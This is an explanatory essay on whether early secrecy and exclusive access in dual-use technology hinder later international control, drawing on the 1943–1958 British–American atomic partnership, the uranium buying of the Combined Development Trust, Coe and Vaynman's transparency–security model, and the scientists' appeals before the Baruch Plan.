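# How early secrecy and exclusive access in dual-use technology affect later international control

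## How early secrecy could help or hinder later international control

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, or both helpful and destructive ones. Nuclear fission is the standard example, since the same reaction drives power stations and bombs. Governments have often developed such technologies in secret or shared them with only a few partners, and companies now do the same. International control, which may be proposed later, means binding limits that states agree on, with some way to check compliance. In 1945–1949 the phrase often also meant that an international body would own the dangerous materials and plants, as in the Baruch Plan that the United States put to the United Nations in 1946.

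Scholars disagree about whether early secrecy makes later international control harder, easier or impossible. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for artificial intelligence (AI) from nuclear history and found that secrecy was a contested theme. This is partly because people use the word for largely unrelated situations.

A state may hide a technology's existence, as the United States did with its atomic bomb until August 1945, or admit that the technology exists but hide how it works. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the American government released the Smyth Report within a week of Hiroshima. This official primer explained the bomb in semi-technical terms and marked off what had to stay secret. Exclusive access means that only a chosen few may use or study a technology, even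 if its existence is public. In 2026, for example, AI developers publicly announced their strongest models but restricted who could use them.

Secrecy about designs, secrecy about what exists, and exclusive access affect international control differently. Inspectors have to know what exists and where it is, but only sometimes how it works, so a state could in principle keep its designs secret forever and still let others check its compliance. Secrecy about what exists is much worse, because nobody can check a limit on something they have not heard of. Exclusive access does mostly political harm, because the excluded states know exactly what they are being denied.

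### Five ways in which secrecy could hinder control

The most familiar way early secrecy can hinder later control is by creating suspicion. A state that discovers a rival's hidden programme has reason to suspect that the rival is hiding more, and may remain suspicious after the hiding has stopped. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how this happened with Iraq. Iraq concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and for years afterwards it concealed parts of that programme and most of its biological weapons work. Outsiders discovered what it was still hiding only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, but American intelligence agencies still concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that it was pursuing the weapons. They relied almost entirely on presumption, and the absence of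 evidence did not surprise them because Iraq was good at hiding things.

Secrecy may also spur rival programmes. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues that states may assume others are secretly developing a prohibited technology, and so have an incentive to do the same. The history of the atomic bomb does not fit this argument neatly. Zaidi and Dafoe trace the acceleration of the Soviet bomb project and the restart of the British one to the use of the bomb in August 1945, which revealed its existence. Perhaps rivals are slowed while a technology's existence is secret, and driven to develop their own once they know of it and are excluded from it.

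The best-documented harm of secrecy is to the advice given inside the government that keeps the secret. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project (the wartime American bomb programme), usually told people that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard, three scientists with inside knowledge, thought it would take far less, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point openly. Groves's confidence rested partly on an American effort to buy up the world's uranium ore, which he treated as a state secret, so hardly anyone could test his reasoning. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, President Truman took his belief in a long monopoly directly from Groves. War planners were also poorly informed. In January 1946 they drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about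 seven at the end of that year. Officials who expect a monopoly to last for decades see little reason to trade it away for international control.

Early secrecy can also create laws and promises that a government cannot easily undo. Once a legislature has made disclosure a crime, diplomats must go back to it before they can offer disclosure, and an ally who shared secrets on the understanding that nobody else would get them will also want a say. American politics in 1946 partly illustrates this. Congress was fighting over who should run atomic energy at home while diplomats negotiated international control. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the overlap did harm on the whole, because conservatives who had backed the military on the domestic law then backed it against the international scheme. The public was also reluctant to give up the secret, with about 70% in surveys from September 1945 opposed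 to sharing it with other countries, although 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long.

Finally, a secret programme leaves no record that outsiders trust. Inspectors usually check a state's activity against a baseline declaration, its account of what it has and has made. If a plant ran for years with no outsider watching, they have only the state's own records for that period. This matters more when the agreed limit is low. A few undeclared bombs change little under a ceiling of a hundred weapons but a great deal under a ban. Some scholars have argued that inspections in Iraq could never have "proved the negative". Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors with permanent access would have done so, and that the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated after the 2003 invasion, did so at modest cost. But the Survey Group worked after the regime had fallen. Its success suggests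 that investigators could reconstruct the past, but doesn't show whether Saddam could ever have let them do so.

### Three ways in which it could help

Keeping a technology secret may give diplomats time to design a control scheme before many states have something to lose by it. Before the bomb existed, Szilard tried to persuade fellow physicists to keep quiet about fission. Grace (2015), one of the studies Hatz reviews, credits him with limited or ambiguous success at best. Ord (2022), also reviewed by Hatz, stresses that Soviet spies got through even the Manhattan Project's security, and infers that rivals would stay close behind any similar project. The American nuclear monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949, but it is doubtful that anyone used those years well, given what Groves had told people about how urgent the matter was.

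Secrecy also keeps a technology from people who might use it recklessly. The Smyth Report is decent evidence that disclosure helps anyone who wants to build the technology. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned an unforeseen poisoning of the reactors at Hanford, where the Manhattan Project made plutonium. Groves cut the passage from the second edition, and Soviet readers noticed the omission by comparing the two. This argument for secrecy depends, though, on the holder not being reckless. While the United States had a monopoly on the bomb, several American generals argued for using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting one.

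A government can also trade its secrets for concessions. In December 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, advised President Roosevelt to give Moscow no atomic information without a "real quid pro quo", such as more liberal rule inside the Soviet Union. By September 1945 he had dropped the idea because he thought the Soviets were unlikely to make such concessions. *Conceal or Reveal?*, by Green and Long, describes the general difficulty as a choice between signalling a secret capability for political advantage and concealing it to protect its value in war. A state can't bargain with a capability it hides completely. The weaker side has secrets to trade too. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, remarked in 1946 that the Soviet Union held only "two cards", American ignorance of its atomic progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that the United States was asking to see both at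 the start.

### The transparency–security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman's theory connects several of these mechanisms. It addresses why two states rarely negotiate the settlement that an arms race would give them, though in principle they could do so and save the cost of arming. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state that wants to be believed can let the other inspect it. In their account, the obstacle is the transparency–security trade-off: inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also expose secrets that a rival could exploit.

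In their model one state might arm and another monitors it. In each period the monitoring state either offers a settlement or takes some costly action, such as war or counter-arming. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer and, if it accepts, whether to arm covertly. It will keep a deal that relies on spies and satellites alone only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

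k is the cost of an attempt to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within the period, and τ is the chance that the monitor notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus that the deal creates over its collapse, W is what the arming state can expect from conflict once it has the new weapon, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and δ is a discount on the future. The left side is the surplus that a cheating state could lose, weighted by the chance that its cheating is noticed. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. A stronger temptation to cheat requires a higher τ, and Coe and Vaynman call the lowest τ that satisfies the condition the "transparency requirement".

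If spies and satellites cannot reach that level, the state must open up. But openness may improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race, and past some point that state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. This limit on openness is called the security requirement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the required level of openness is at or below the limit. In the model, if inspection exposed nothing of military use, there would be no limit and the two sides would always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both sides can arm.

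The evidence comes from three settings, one of which is Iraq. The Special Security Office there was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so inspectors who questioned its staff about the programmes would also learn about his security. Iraq's fear of this was reasonable, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting plots against him.

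Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in plain view, but not armies or air forces, because limits on those would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty did not want inspectors because some of its stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", and Britain's safety depended on other countries not knowing this.

The Cold War case is the most instructive because the trade-off between verification and secrecy changed while the weapons stayed the same. In 1980–83, American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. In 1985–87, they asked for access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.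 Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were mostly using secrecy to protect waste and incompetence. These changes led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

The arms races in these settings make up about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures how large the races were, but does not show how much of each the trade-off caused. The archival evidence that officials worried about exposure is more persuasive. Companies have worried about exposure too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts how American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

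The model has no term for a state's past, but past secrecy could enter it in three ways. Without a trusted record, the monitor learns less from a given inspection, which lowers τ. Expertise left over from a hidden programme, such as that of the scientists Iraq kept, makes a restart quicker and so raises λ. And if a government placed the technology inside military bases to keep it secret, each inspection exposes more of the other secrets held there. Coe and Vaynman call such secrets "colocated" and expect a milder trade-off where civilian firms own the sites.

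### An illustrative calculation

An undisclosed history could by itself make an agreement not worth signing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side gains 10 from an agreement, loses 2 through exposure at each inspection, and will not cheat once the chance of detection reaches 0.6. If each inspection adds 0.2 to that chance, three are enough, and each side loses 6, for a net gain of 4. If the history is undisclosed, inspectors do not know what they ought to find, and each inspection might add only 0.1. Six are then needed, and neither side should sign because each would lose 12 to gain 10.

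| Case | Detection added per inspection | Inspections needed | Exposure cost | Net gain to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted record | 0.2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Undisclosed history | 0.1 | 6 | 12 | −2 |
| Undisclosed history, less revealing inspections (1.5 each) | 0.1 | 6 | 9 | 1 |

The bottom row shows that the loss is reversible. If the parties can cut the exposure from each visit below about 1.67, the agreement has a net benefit again, even with the history still undisclosed. The single-plant sensor was roughly the kind of device that could do this. The example crudely adds up the detection chances from each visit. If each inspection instead had an independent chance of catching a cheat, the parties would need five visits with a trusted record and nine without one, and even the agreement with the trusted record would have a net benefit of zero.

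### Why the cause is hard to establish

If secret technologies escaped international control more often than open ones, that would be only weak evidence that secrecy was the cause, because states choose what to hide. They hide what they most want to keep, so a weapon that a government considers decisive will be both secret and hard to bargain away, whether or not the secrecy has any effect. Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal a hidden capability when an adversary probably could not counter it. The capabilities that stay hidden are then disproportionately those an adversary could counter, and inspecting them would be dangerous whatever their history.

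The nature of the technology also makes it hard to isolate the effect of early secrecy. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two features: how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the economy rely on the technology. Where the uses are hard to tell apart and reliance is wide, as with drones and cyber weapons, states reached almost no agreements. Vaynman and Volpe call this region a "dead zone". Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but its range of uses is narrow, which they say is why states could accept intensive inspections. Neither feature concerns how secret the technology's early years were. A fair test of secrecy's effect would compare secret and open technologies that match on both features, but 24 technologies will not yield many such pairs.

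Others think that the parties' aims determine whether control can work. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, scorns the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they deem critical to their goals. Coe and Vaynman argue that hostile aims do not matter if cheating is visible at once and brings a response. The Institute doubts that the response would come, because it thinks Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process. If the Institute is right, better inspection would not rescue an agreement, and the secrecy that made inspection difficult was never the main obstacle.

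We can't test whether an open Manhattan Project would have led to international control of nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the failed attempt at control in the 1940s as close to a single observation, and recommend studying the decisions along the way more than the outcome. They think that secrecy did real damage, but also that the failure was overdetermined. Stalin was fully committed to his own bomb after August 1945, and clearer, more transparent policymaking in Washington would probably not have changed the result. The events that might have changed it, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945, were unlikely.

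Early secrecy could rule out a later agreement (foreclosure) or only delay it, and the absence of a treaty is consistent with both. The evidence would support foreclosure if parties who otherwise want a deal cited the hidden past as their reason for refusing, and if the obstacle remained after relations improved, new inspection methods became available and the secret itself was published. Records that no forensic work can restore would also support it. Evidence against foreclosure would include archives in which negotiators refuse for unrelated reasons, equally poor results for technologies developed openly, and, most importantly, a verified agreement on a technology with a secret past. The INF Treaty is one such agreement, since both superpowers had spent decades hiding their missile work from each other.

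Delay can still do harm, because some agreements are possible only for a limited time. An agreement to stop before a second country had the bomb was possible, if it ever was, only until 1949. Even secrecy that only delayed serious talks past that year would have ruled it out, though states could still have negotiated limits on the arsenals that followed.

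## The British–American atomic partnership, 1943–1958

The United States and Britain finished the first atomic bomb under an agreement that gave each a veto over the other's use of it. By early 1948 the veto had ended and the Americans had stopped sharing most of what they knew about atomic plants and weapons. Close exchange resumed only in 1958. The case is useful because Britain first had exclusive access and then lost most of it, while the French government never had it. Canada, a junior third member, lost access when Britain did and never built a bomb.

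### The Quebec Agreement

The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* recounts that British scientists had helped push the Americans into a full bomb programme. But in 1942, as the Manhattan Project got going, the Americans reduced the exchange of information with them to very little. Stimson defended this on the grounds that the United States was doing ninety per cent of the work. In December 1942 Roosevelt agreed to pass on only what Britain could use during the war, even if that slowed the American project.

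Churchill wanted to restore the exchange and establish a joint monopoly that would outlast the war. He told Bush that without one, Germany or Russia might get the weapon first and use it for blackmail. The State Department's *List of papers* for the 1943 conferences documents his campaign. On 16 February he reminded Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, about reciprocity. Hopkins asked exactly what the misunderstanding was, and Churchill replied with a request to resume cooperation and a memorandum on its history.

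Roosevelt gave way at Quebec on 19 August 1943. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) refers to the project by its British code name, "Tube Alloys", and opens with three promises. Neither country would use the bomb against the other, use it against anyone else without the other's consent, or give third parties any information about it "except by mutual consent".

In return, Churchill gave up any postwar interest in the industrial and commercial side of atomic energy beyond what the American President considered fair. The fourth clause of the Quebec Agreement justified this concession on the grounds that the United States was bearing most of the cost of production. It in effect left the future of British nuclear power to the President's judgement.

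The fifth clause created the Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. It would agree on the programme of work, divide up scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement. The same clause set three levels of exchange. Committee members and their immediate advisers would share everything, and scientists would share research with their counterparts in the same part of the project. The two sides would make ad hoc arrangements for sharing information on the design, construction and operation of large plants, as far as this helped to finish the bomb quickly. A country needs this knowledge of plants to make its own bombs, but the agreement gave Britain no clear claim to it after the war.

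Few people knew what the two leaders had signed. On 19 August, Roosevelt approved an agreement that created a combined committee and named Bush as a member, apparently without telling him. On 23 August, Bush told Roosevelt in a memorandum, reposted in *America at war! (1941--)*, that he was still awaiting instructions on exchange with the British, and suggested convening such a committee. Congress did not learn of the agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). The treaty record in the UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) dates its publication as a government paper to 1954.

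### The Hyde Park aide-mémoire

Churchill and Roosevelt went further in September 1944, when they initialled a short note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) gives its three paragraphs. In the first, they rejected the suggestion that they should tell the world about the project "with a view to an international agreement regarding its control and use". They would keep it utterly secret, though when a bomb was ready they might, "after mature consideration", use it against Japan. In the second, they promised full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat, until both governments agreed to end it. In the third, they ordered enquiries into Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had urged both men to approach the Soviet Union.

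The promise of post-war collaboration was new. At Quebec, the two leaders had aimed only to finish the bomb, and Churchill had disclaimed the commercial benefits that the new note seemed to restore.

Roosevelt showed the note to none of his advisers, according to the Department of Energy's history. But a British official wrote on his government's copy that another copy had gone to Admiral Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, to pass to Churchill's scientific adviser, so Leahy at least handled it. Bush saw the President a few days later and suspected that he planned to hold the bomb jointly with Britain and use it to police the world. He warned Stimson that this might drive the Soviets to extraordinary efforts of their own. Truman knew nothing of the note when he became President in April 1945.

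Stimson had spent months working on American policy for international control, but after Roosevelt's death he had to ask the British for an authenticated text of what the President had promised them, because American officials had none. Churchill sent him a photograph of the text, which the Air Ministry had taken and a trusted officer had flown out, with a covering letter that survives as *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

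### Buying up uranium and thorium

The two governments also tried to own the raw materials. In June 1944 they set up the Combined Development Trust, chaired by Groves, to acquire uranium and thorium, a metal that a reactor can convert into a bomb-usable form of uranium. Groves first ran a secret survey in which staff reviewed tens of thousands of documents on more than fifty countries, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account.

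The Trust's main target was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. In an agreement that the State Department later published, Belgium agreed to control its ores "for the protection of civilization", and the mine's owners contracted to sell to the Trust. By December 1945, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, Groves was also seeking complete control of Portugal's deposits, which he thought were large enough to supply extensive experiments by another country. The British had got the Indian state of Travancore to stop mining its thorium-bearing sands while they negotiated.

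In the same month Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, summed up what the Trust's survey had found about uranium:

| Kind of supply | Trust countries and their territories | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
| Large lower-grade deposits, ready for early development | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
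| Large low-grade deposits, ten or more years away and regardless of cost | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Soviet Union and Argentina) |

Groves's 97% figure referred to current output, but later writers often treat it as a share of all the uranium then known, as the historian Michael Gordin does in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Groves's own letter placed most of the large, low-grade deposits outside the Trust's reach. He discounted these because he thought the Soviet Union could work its deposits only if "costs of production are completely disregarded". He told the Combined Policy Committee that there was no evidence of high-grade ore on Soviet territory.

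For a few years the policy seems to have worked. Gordin, who has written a book on the end of the American monopoly, judges that the shortage of ore significantly hampered the Soviet project. The deposits in Tajikistan and Kazakhstan were remote, and most of the early ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. In July 1949 American intelligence analysts estimated Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, of which 470 to 700 tons came from outside the country. According to a covering memorandum in the State Department's files, they expected the mines of Saxony to run out in about a year, and all the mines then in use to yield a total of about 2,500 tons of uranium metal by 1957.

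The 1949 forecast of Soviet uranium supply was far too low. East German mines alone produced some 230,000 tonnes between 1947 and 1990. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) summarises a later American estimate that the Soviet Union had obtained around 130,000 tonnes by the end of 1960, about fifty times the 1949 forecast for 1957. The comparison is a little unfair, since the later estimate covers three more years and includes mines that opened after 1949. Still, the Trust's strategy depended on there being little more uranium to find, and uranium turned out to be fairly common once governments had a reason to look for it.

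Even a correct estimate would not have made the strategy safe. Groves assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of only 100 tons, and he conceded that nobody could acquire all of the world's supply. Even the lowest 1949 estimate put the Soviet stock at more than ten times that amount. Groves had also reasoned about cost as an engineer on a budget would. Gordin thinks the American forecasts failed to account for Stalin's willingness to starve the civilian economy and strip factories from Eastern Europe. In July 1949, analysts gave mid-1950 as the earliest feasible date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one within two months.

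### How exchange ended

In November 1945 Truman, Attlee (Churchill's successor) and the Canadian Prime Minister, Mackenzie King, signed a one-page memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Within six months their officials were deadlocked over what it meant. The fullest short account is *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, which Gordon Arneson, a State Department adviser, wrote some years later to brief his colleagues.

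The Combined Policy Committee began by drafting a replacement for the Quebec Agreement. The American members then asked whether Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, under which member states register their treaties, would require them to register the new agreement. Registration would have made the partnership public just as the UN was taking up international control. In April 1946 the British proposed avoiding a formal agreement by recording the terms in the committee's minutes. The Americans, with Canadian support, replied that this would change the basis of cooperation, so they would still have to report it.

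Meanwhile Britain had announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium. American officials doubted whether they should help build such plants in a country so exposed to attack. Attlee argued by telegram that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war for the common project, and so had a right to information that would speed up its programme. He complained that the Americans cooperated readily over ore, which benefited them, but much less on matters that would help Britain. Truman answered that he had never understood the November memorandum to cover the design and operation of plants. He thought "full and effective cooperation" applied only to basic science.

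Truman's reading fits the Quebec Agreement better than the memorandum he had signed, because the Agreement distinguished plants from research and the memorandum did not. In any case, the Americans had already refused Britain the information it most wanted when Congress first passed a law on the subject.

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, on 1 August 1946. It created a legal category, "restricted data", for information about making weapons, producing fissile material and generating power, with penalties up to death for passing it on with intent to harm the United States. It banned exchanges with any nation on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and it made no exception for Britain. American officials who might have softened their refusal to share information in 1947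 or 1948 now had to work within the statute.

### Did Congress act in ignorance?

A common explanation for the Act's severity towards Britain is that Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement. Churchill later said McMahon had told him in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if senators had seen the agreement.

Most members of Congress knew that there had been a partnership, since Truman had described it publicly on the day of Hiroshima, but they did not know the terms of the Quebec Agreement, including Britain's veto over the use of the bomb. The executive could have told them before the Atomic Energy Act became law. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had chaired a meeting on replacing the agreement eight months earlier, in December 1945. Robert Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, admitted Congress's earlier ignorance when he told the congressional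 committee on atomic energy that American policy towards the partnership now rested on its members' knowledge, "as was not formerly the case".

Knowledge of the agreement is much less likely to have made Congress generous. When legislators did learn of it, Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper were "very disturbed" by the British veto and pressed the administration to get rid of it, according to a note by Arneson attached to Jessup (1950), *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*. In March 1946, with the bill still before the Senate, British police had arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed secrets to the Soviets while working on the Canadian part of the project. It would have been a poor moment to ask for a British exception. McMahon made his remark six years later, to a visiting Prime Minister, so it deserves less weight than how Vandenberg and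 Hickenlooper reacted at the time. Disclosure in 1946 might well have ended the British veto sooner without saving the exchange of information.

### The bargain of 1948

By 1947 Britain held uranium ore that the Americans needed. During the war all the ore had gone into American weapons, and British members of the committee had recorded that this left their country without any reserve, according to minutes that the State Department published. In July 1946 the two governments agreed to split new supplies equally for the time being. Britain could not yet use its half, so its stockpile grew to about 3,200 tons while the American programme ran short.

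American negotiators wanted to get the ore and end the wartime agreements. Lovett told Congress that the British delegation had come with instructions not to ship "a single pound" from the stockpile. The Americans replied that nobody in the Western world could feel secure if American bomb production faltered. The British went home to consult and came back willing to settle. The two sides reached a "modus vivendi", an informal working arrangement, in the form of a committee minute dated 7 January 1948. Lovett's lawyers advised him that it did not need the Senate's approval.

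The United States got all of the Congo's uranium output for two years, as well as 250 tons already on their way to Britain and most of the British stockpile. The Quebec Agreement lapsed, and with it Britain's veto over the use of the bomb and the American President's say over British nuclear industry. In return, Britain received information in nine agreed areas, so far as American law allowed. "We stand to learn more than we give," Lovett told the committee. Arneson later conceded that even in those areas the United States had been more restrictive than Britain wanted, and he blamed the Atomic Energy Act.

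Britain briefly regained something like its veto during the Korean War. On 7 December 1950 Truman told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not make it any better. His advisers were alarmed, and the next day they drafted a communiqué that committed him only to keeping the Prime Minister informed. They also asked the British to strike the original promise from the minutes, and the British removed it from the copy they sent to Washington but kept it in their own.

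### The British and French bombs

Attlee's government decided to make plutonium before it decided to build a weapon. When it announced the reactors in early 1946, it spoke of research and eventual "industrial or military application". In January 1947 a small group of ministers decided, without telling most of the Cabinet, to build a bomb. Britain tested its first device off the north-west coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. William Penney, who led the design work, had been one of the British scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory.

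Several French physicists worked on the British and Canadian side of the wartime project. In July 1944 three of them told General de Gaulle in confidence, during his visit to Ottawa, that an atomic bomb was being developed. De Gaulle founded the French atomic energy commission in October 1945. In its first years it did civilian research under Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Communist who opposed building weapons. French governments began moving towards a bomb in 1954, after defeat in Indochina and amid arguments over German rearmament. They moved further after the United States forced Britain and France to abandon the Suez operation in 1956. France tested its bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960.

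### Exchange restored

The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made Washington keener to pool scientific work with its allies, and by then Britain had tested its own hydrogen bombs. In the summer of 1958 Congress amended the atomic energy law to let the executive share weapon design information with allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Only Britain qualified. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958 and, under it and a 1959 amendment, have exchanged weapon designs, nuclear materials and submarine reactor technology ever since. The provisions on transfers of materials and equipment had to be renewed, usually every ten years, until a 2024 amendment removed their expiry date.

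Congress had shut allies out in 1946 partly to stop the knowledge from spreading, but under the condition in the 1958 amendment it readmitted the one ally that had built the bomb anyway. A government still excluded could conclude that it had to get most of the way to a bomb on its own before the United States would help.

### Did exclusion push allies into their own programmes?

The best evidence that American exclusion encouraged Britain to build its own bomb is what British ministers said in private. In October 1946, Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, joined a meeting where his colleagues were ready to drop an expensive uranium enrichment plant. An official who was present later recalled Bevin saying that he did not want any future Foreign Secretary to be talked to by an American Secretary of State as Byrnes had just talked to him. Exclusion also raised the cost of a British bomb, because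 British engineers had to work out for themselves how to build plants that the Americans were already running.

But the order of events fits the claim poorly. Britain chose to build plutonium reactors while it still expected American help, and according to Arneson's account, the announcement of those reactors hardened American opposition to exchange. The British programme was therefore at least partly a cause of the exclusion. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, thought the decision to build a bomb was almost instinctive and came from a general assumption that a great power must have such an important weapon. If she was right, a friendlier Congress would have helped Britain get the bomb sooner and more cheaply.

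Like Britain, Canada sat on the Combined Policy Committee and was excluded by the same American law. It had a large wartime nuclear project and its own uranium, and could probably have built a bomb, but it did not try. Exclusion alone was evidently not enough to make a capable ally start a weapons programme it did not already want.

France fits the claim even less well. Nobody had promised it anything, and its government took almost a decade to turn seriously to weapons, which it then did because of Indochina, Germany and Suez. The American refusal to help probably reinforced de Gaulle's view that France could not rely on others, but the programme was well advanced by the time he returned to power in 1958.

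Britain might not have built its own bomb if the United States had offered a partnership generous enough to replace it. The two governments discussed an arrangement of this kind in 1949, with production concentrated in North America and some of the weapons allotted to Britain. The talks ended after Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed in January 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union. The claim that exclusion caused the British bomb assumes that Attlee would have accepted dependence on such terms. Nobody can know whether he would have, and by then his government had spent three years building a bomb.

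### Did promises to Britain limit what others could be offered?

Under the Quebec Agreement, Washington formally needed British consent to tell Moscow anything about the bomb, and in July 1945 the two governments jointly settled what Truman might say to Stalin. Bundy and Makins, the secretaries of the Combined Policy Committee, recorded the advice that if Stalin asked for details, Truman could say he was not prepared to go further at present. But neither government wished to use the veto, and there is little sign that it held Truman back. Stimson had already advised him in June to disclose no secrets until international control was in place. In their joint declaration of 15 November 1945, the partners offered to share basic science with everybody but held back the industrial details (Truman Library, 1945).

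The clause had more effect on France, because Britain's promise to the United States limited what it could do for the French. Britain had made patent arrangements with the French physicists who joined its project in 1940, and felt it owed them something. When one of them, Hans von Halban, visited Joliot-Curie in liberated Paris in late 1944 with British approval, Groves was furious and treated the visit as a breach of the Quebec Agreement.

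In the 1946 negotiations, efforts at international control limited the partnership, rather than the reverse. The American members refused Britain a new agreement because, they said, nothing should compromise the discussions at the United Nations. That may have been an excuse, given their worries about British reactors, but the problem with Article 102 of the UN Charter was real. An exclusive partnership could coexist with an offer of international control only if it was not written down in a form that had to be registered. The modus vivendi of 1948 avoided registration by being informal, and Lovett described it as a stopgap until there was a convention on international control.

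The ore policy is the hardest part of the partnership to reconcile with that offer. In December 1945, less than three weeks after the three leaders had called for a UN commission on atomic energy, Groves asked the Combined Policy Committee to reaffirm that the Trust should seek exclusive control of deposits "wherever they might be situated". Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson, saw no alternative until some wider arrangement existed, and the other members agreed. The policy did not legally rule out international ownership, since the partners could have given up the ore later. But Donald Maclean, a senior diplomat at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, was a Soviet agent, and Stalin knew something of the Trust's work through espionage. Soviet leaders could therefore compare the public offer of international control with the private effort to corner the ore supply.

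## From Bohr's appeal to the Baruch Plan, 1944–1949

While Churchill and Roosevelt were arranging to hold the bomb jointly, a few scientists who knew about it wanted them to tell the Soviet Union before anyone used it. The scientists expected the American lead to last only a few years and feared an arms race afterwards. Neither leader took the advice. In June 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union would not accept the terms. Historians still disagree about whether approaching the Soviet Union earlier would have produced a better result.

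### Bohr, Bush and Conant

Bohr put his case to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. His fullest statement was a memorandum for Roosevelt dated July 1944, which Zaidi and Dafoe summarise. He thought that only international control could prevent an arms race, and that the United States should therefore tell the Soviet Union about its project and open negotiations. He wanted a complete exchange of information, some "guarantee of common security" and cooperation among scientists. He did not explain how anyone would check compliance, who would hold the uranium, what would become of the existing plants or in what order these steps should happen, so negotiators would have had to work out those details themselves.

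Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression. But Roosevelt rarely disagreed with visitors to their faces, and he seems to have concluded mainly that Bohr might be a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. A few weeks after the meeting, the two leaders initialled the Hyde Park note, which ruled out telling the world about the atomic bomb project.

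Bush and Conant came to a similar view from inside the government. In a memorandum to Stimson on 30 September 1944, they estimated that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. They proposed sharing all the basic science, keeping only the manufacturing and military details secret, and giving an international organisation free access to laboratories, plants and military facilities everywhere. They warned that excessive secrecy could start a race with the Soviet Union, and that the United States could not count on monopolising the raw materials. Groves had begun trying to secure such a monopoly three months earlier. According to the Department of Energy, neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt.

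### The Franck Report

In June 1945, a committee of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, made the argument again in a paper for the Secretary of War, the *"Franck Report"* (1945). They considered two ways the United States might stay safe without an agreement and rejected both.

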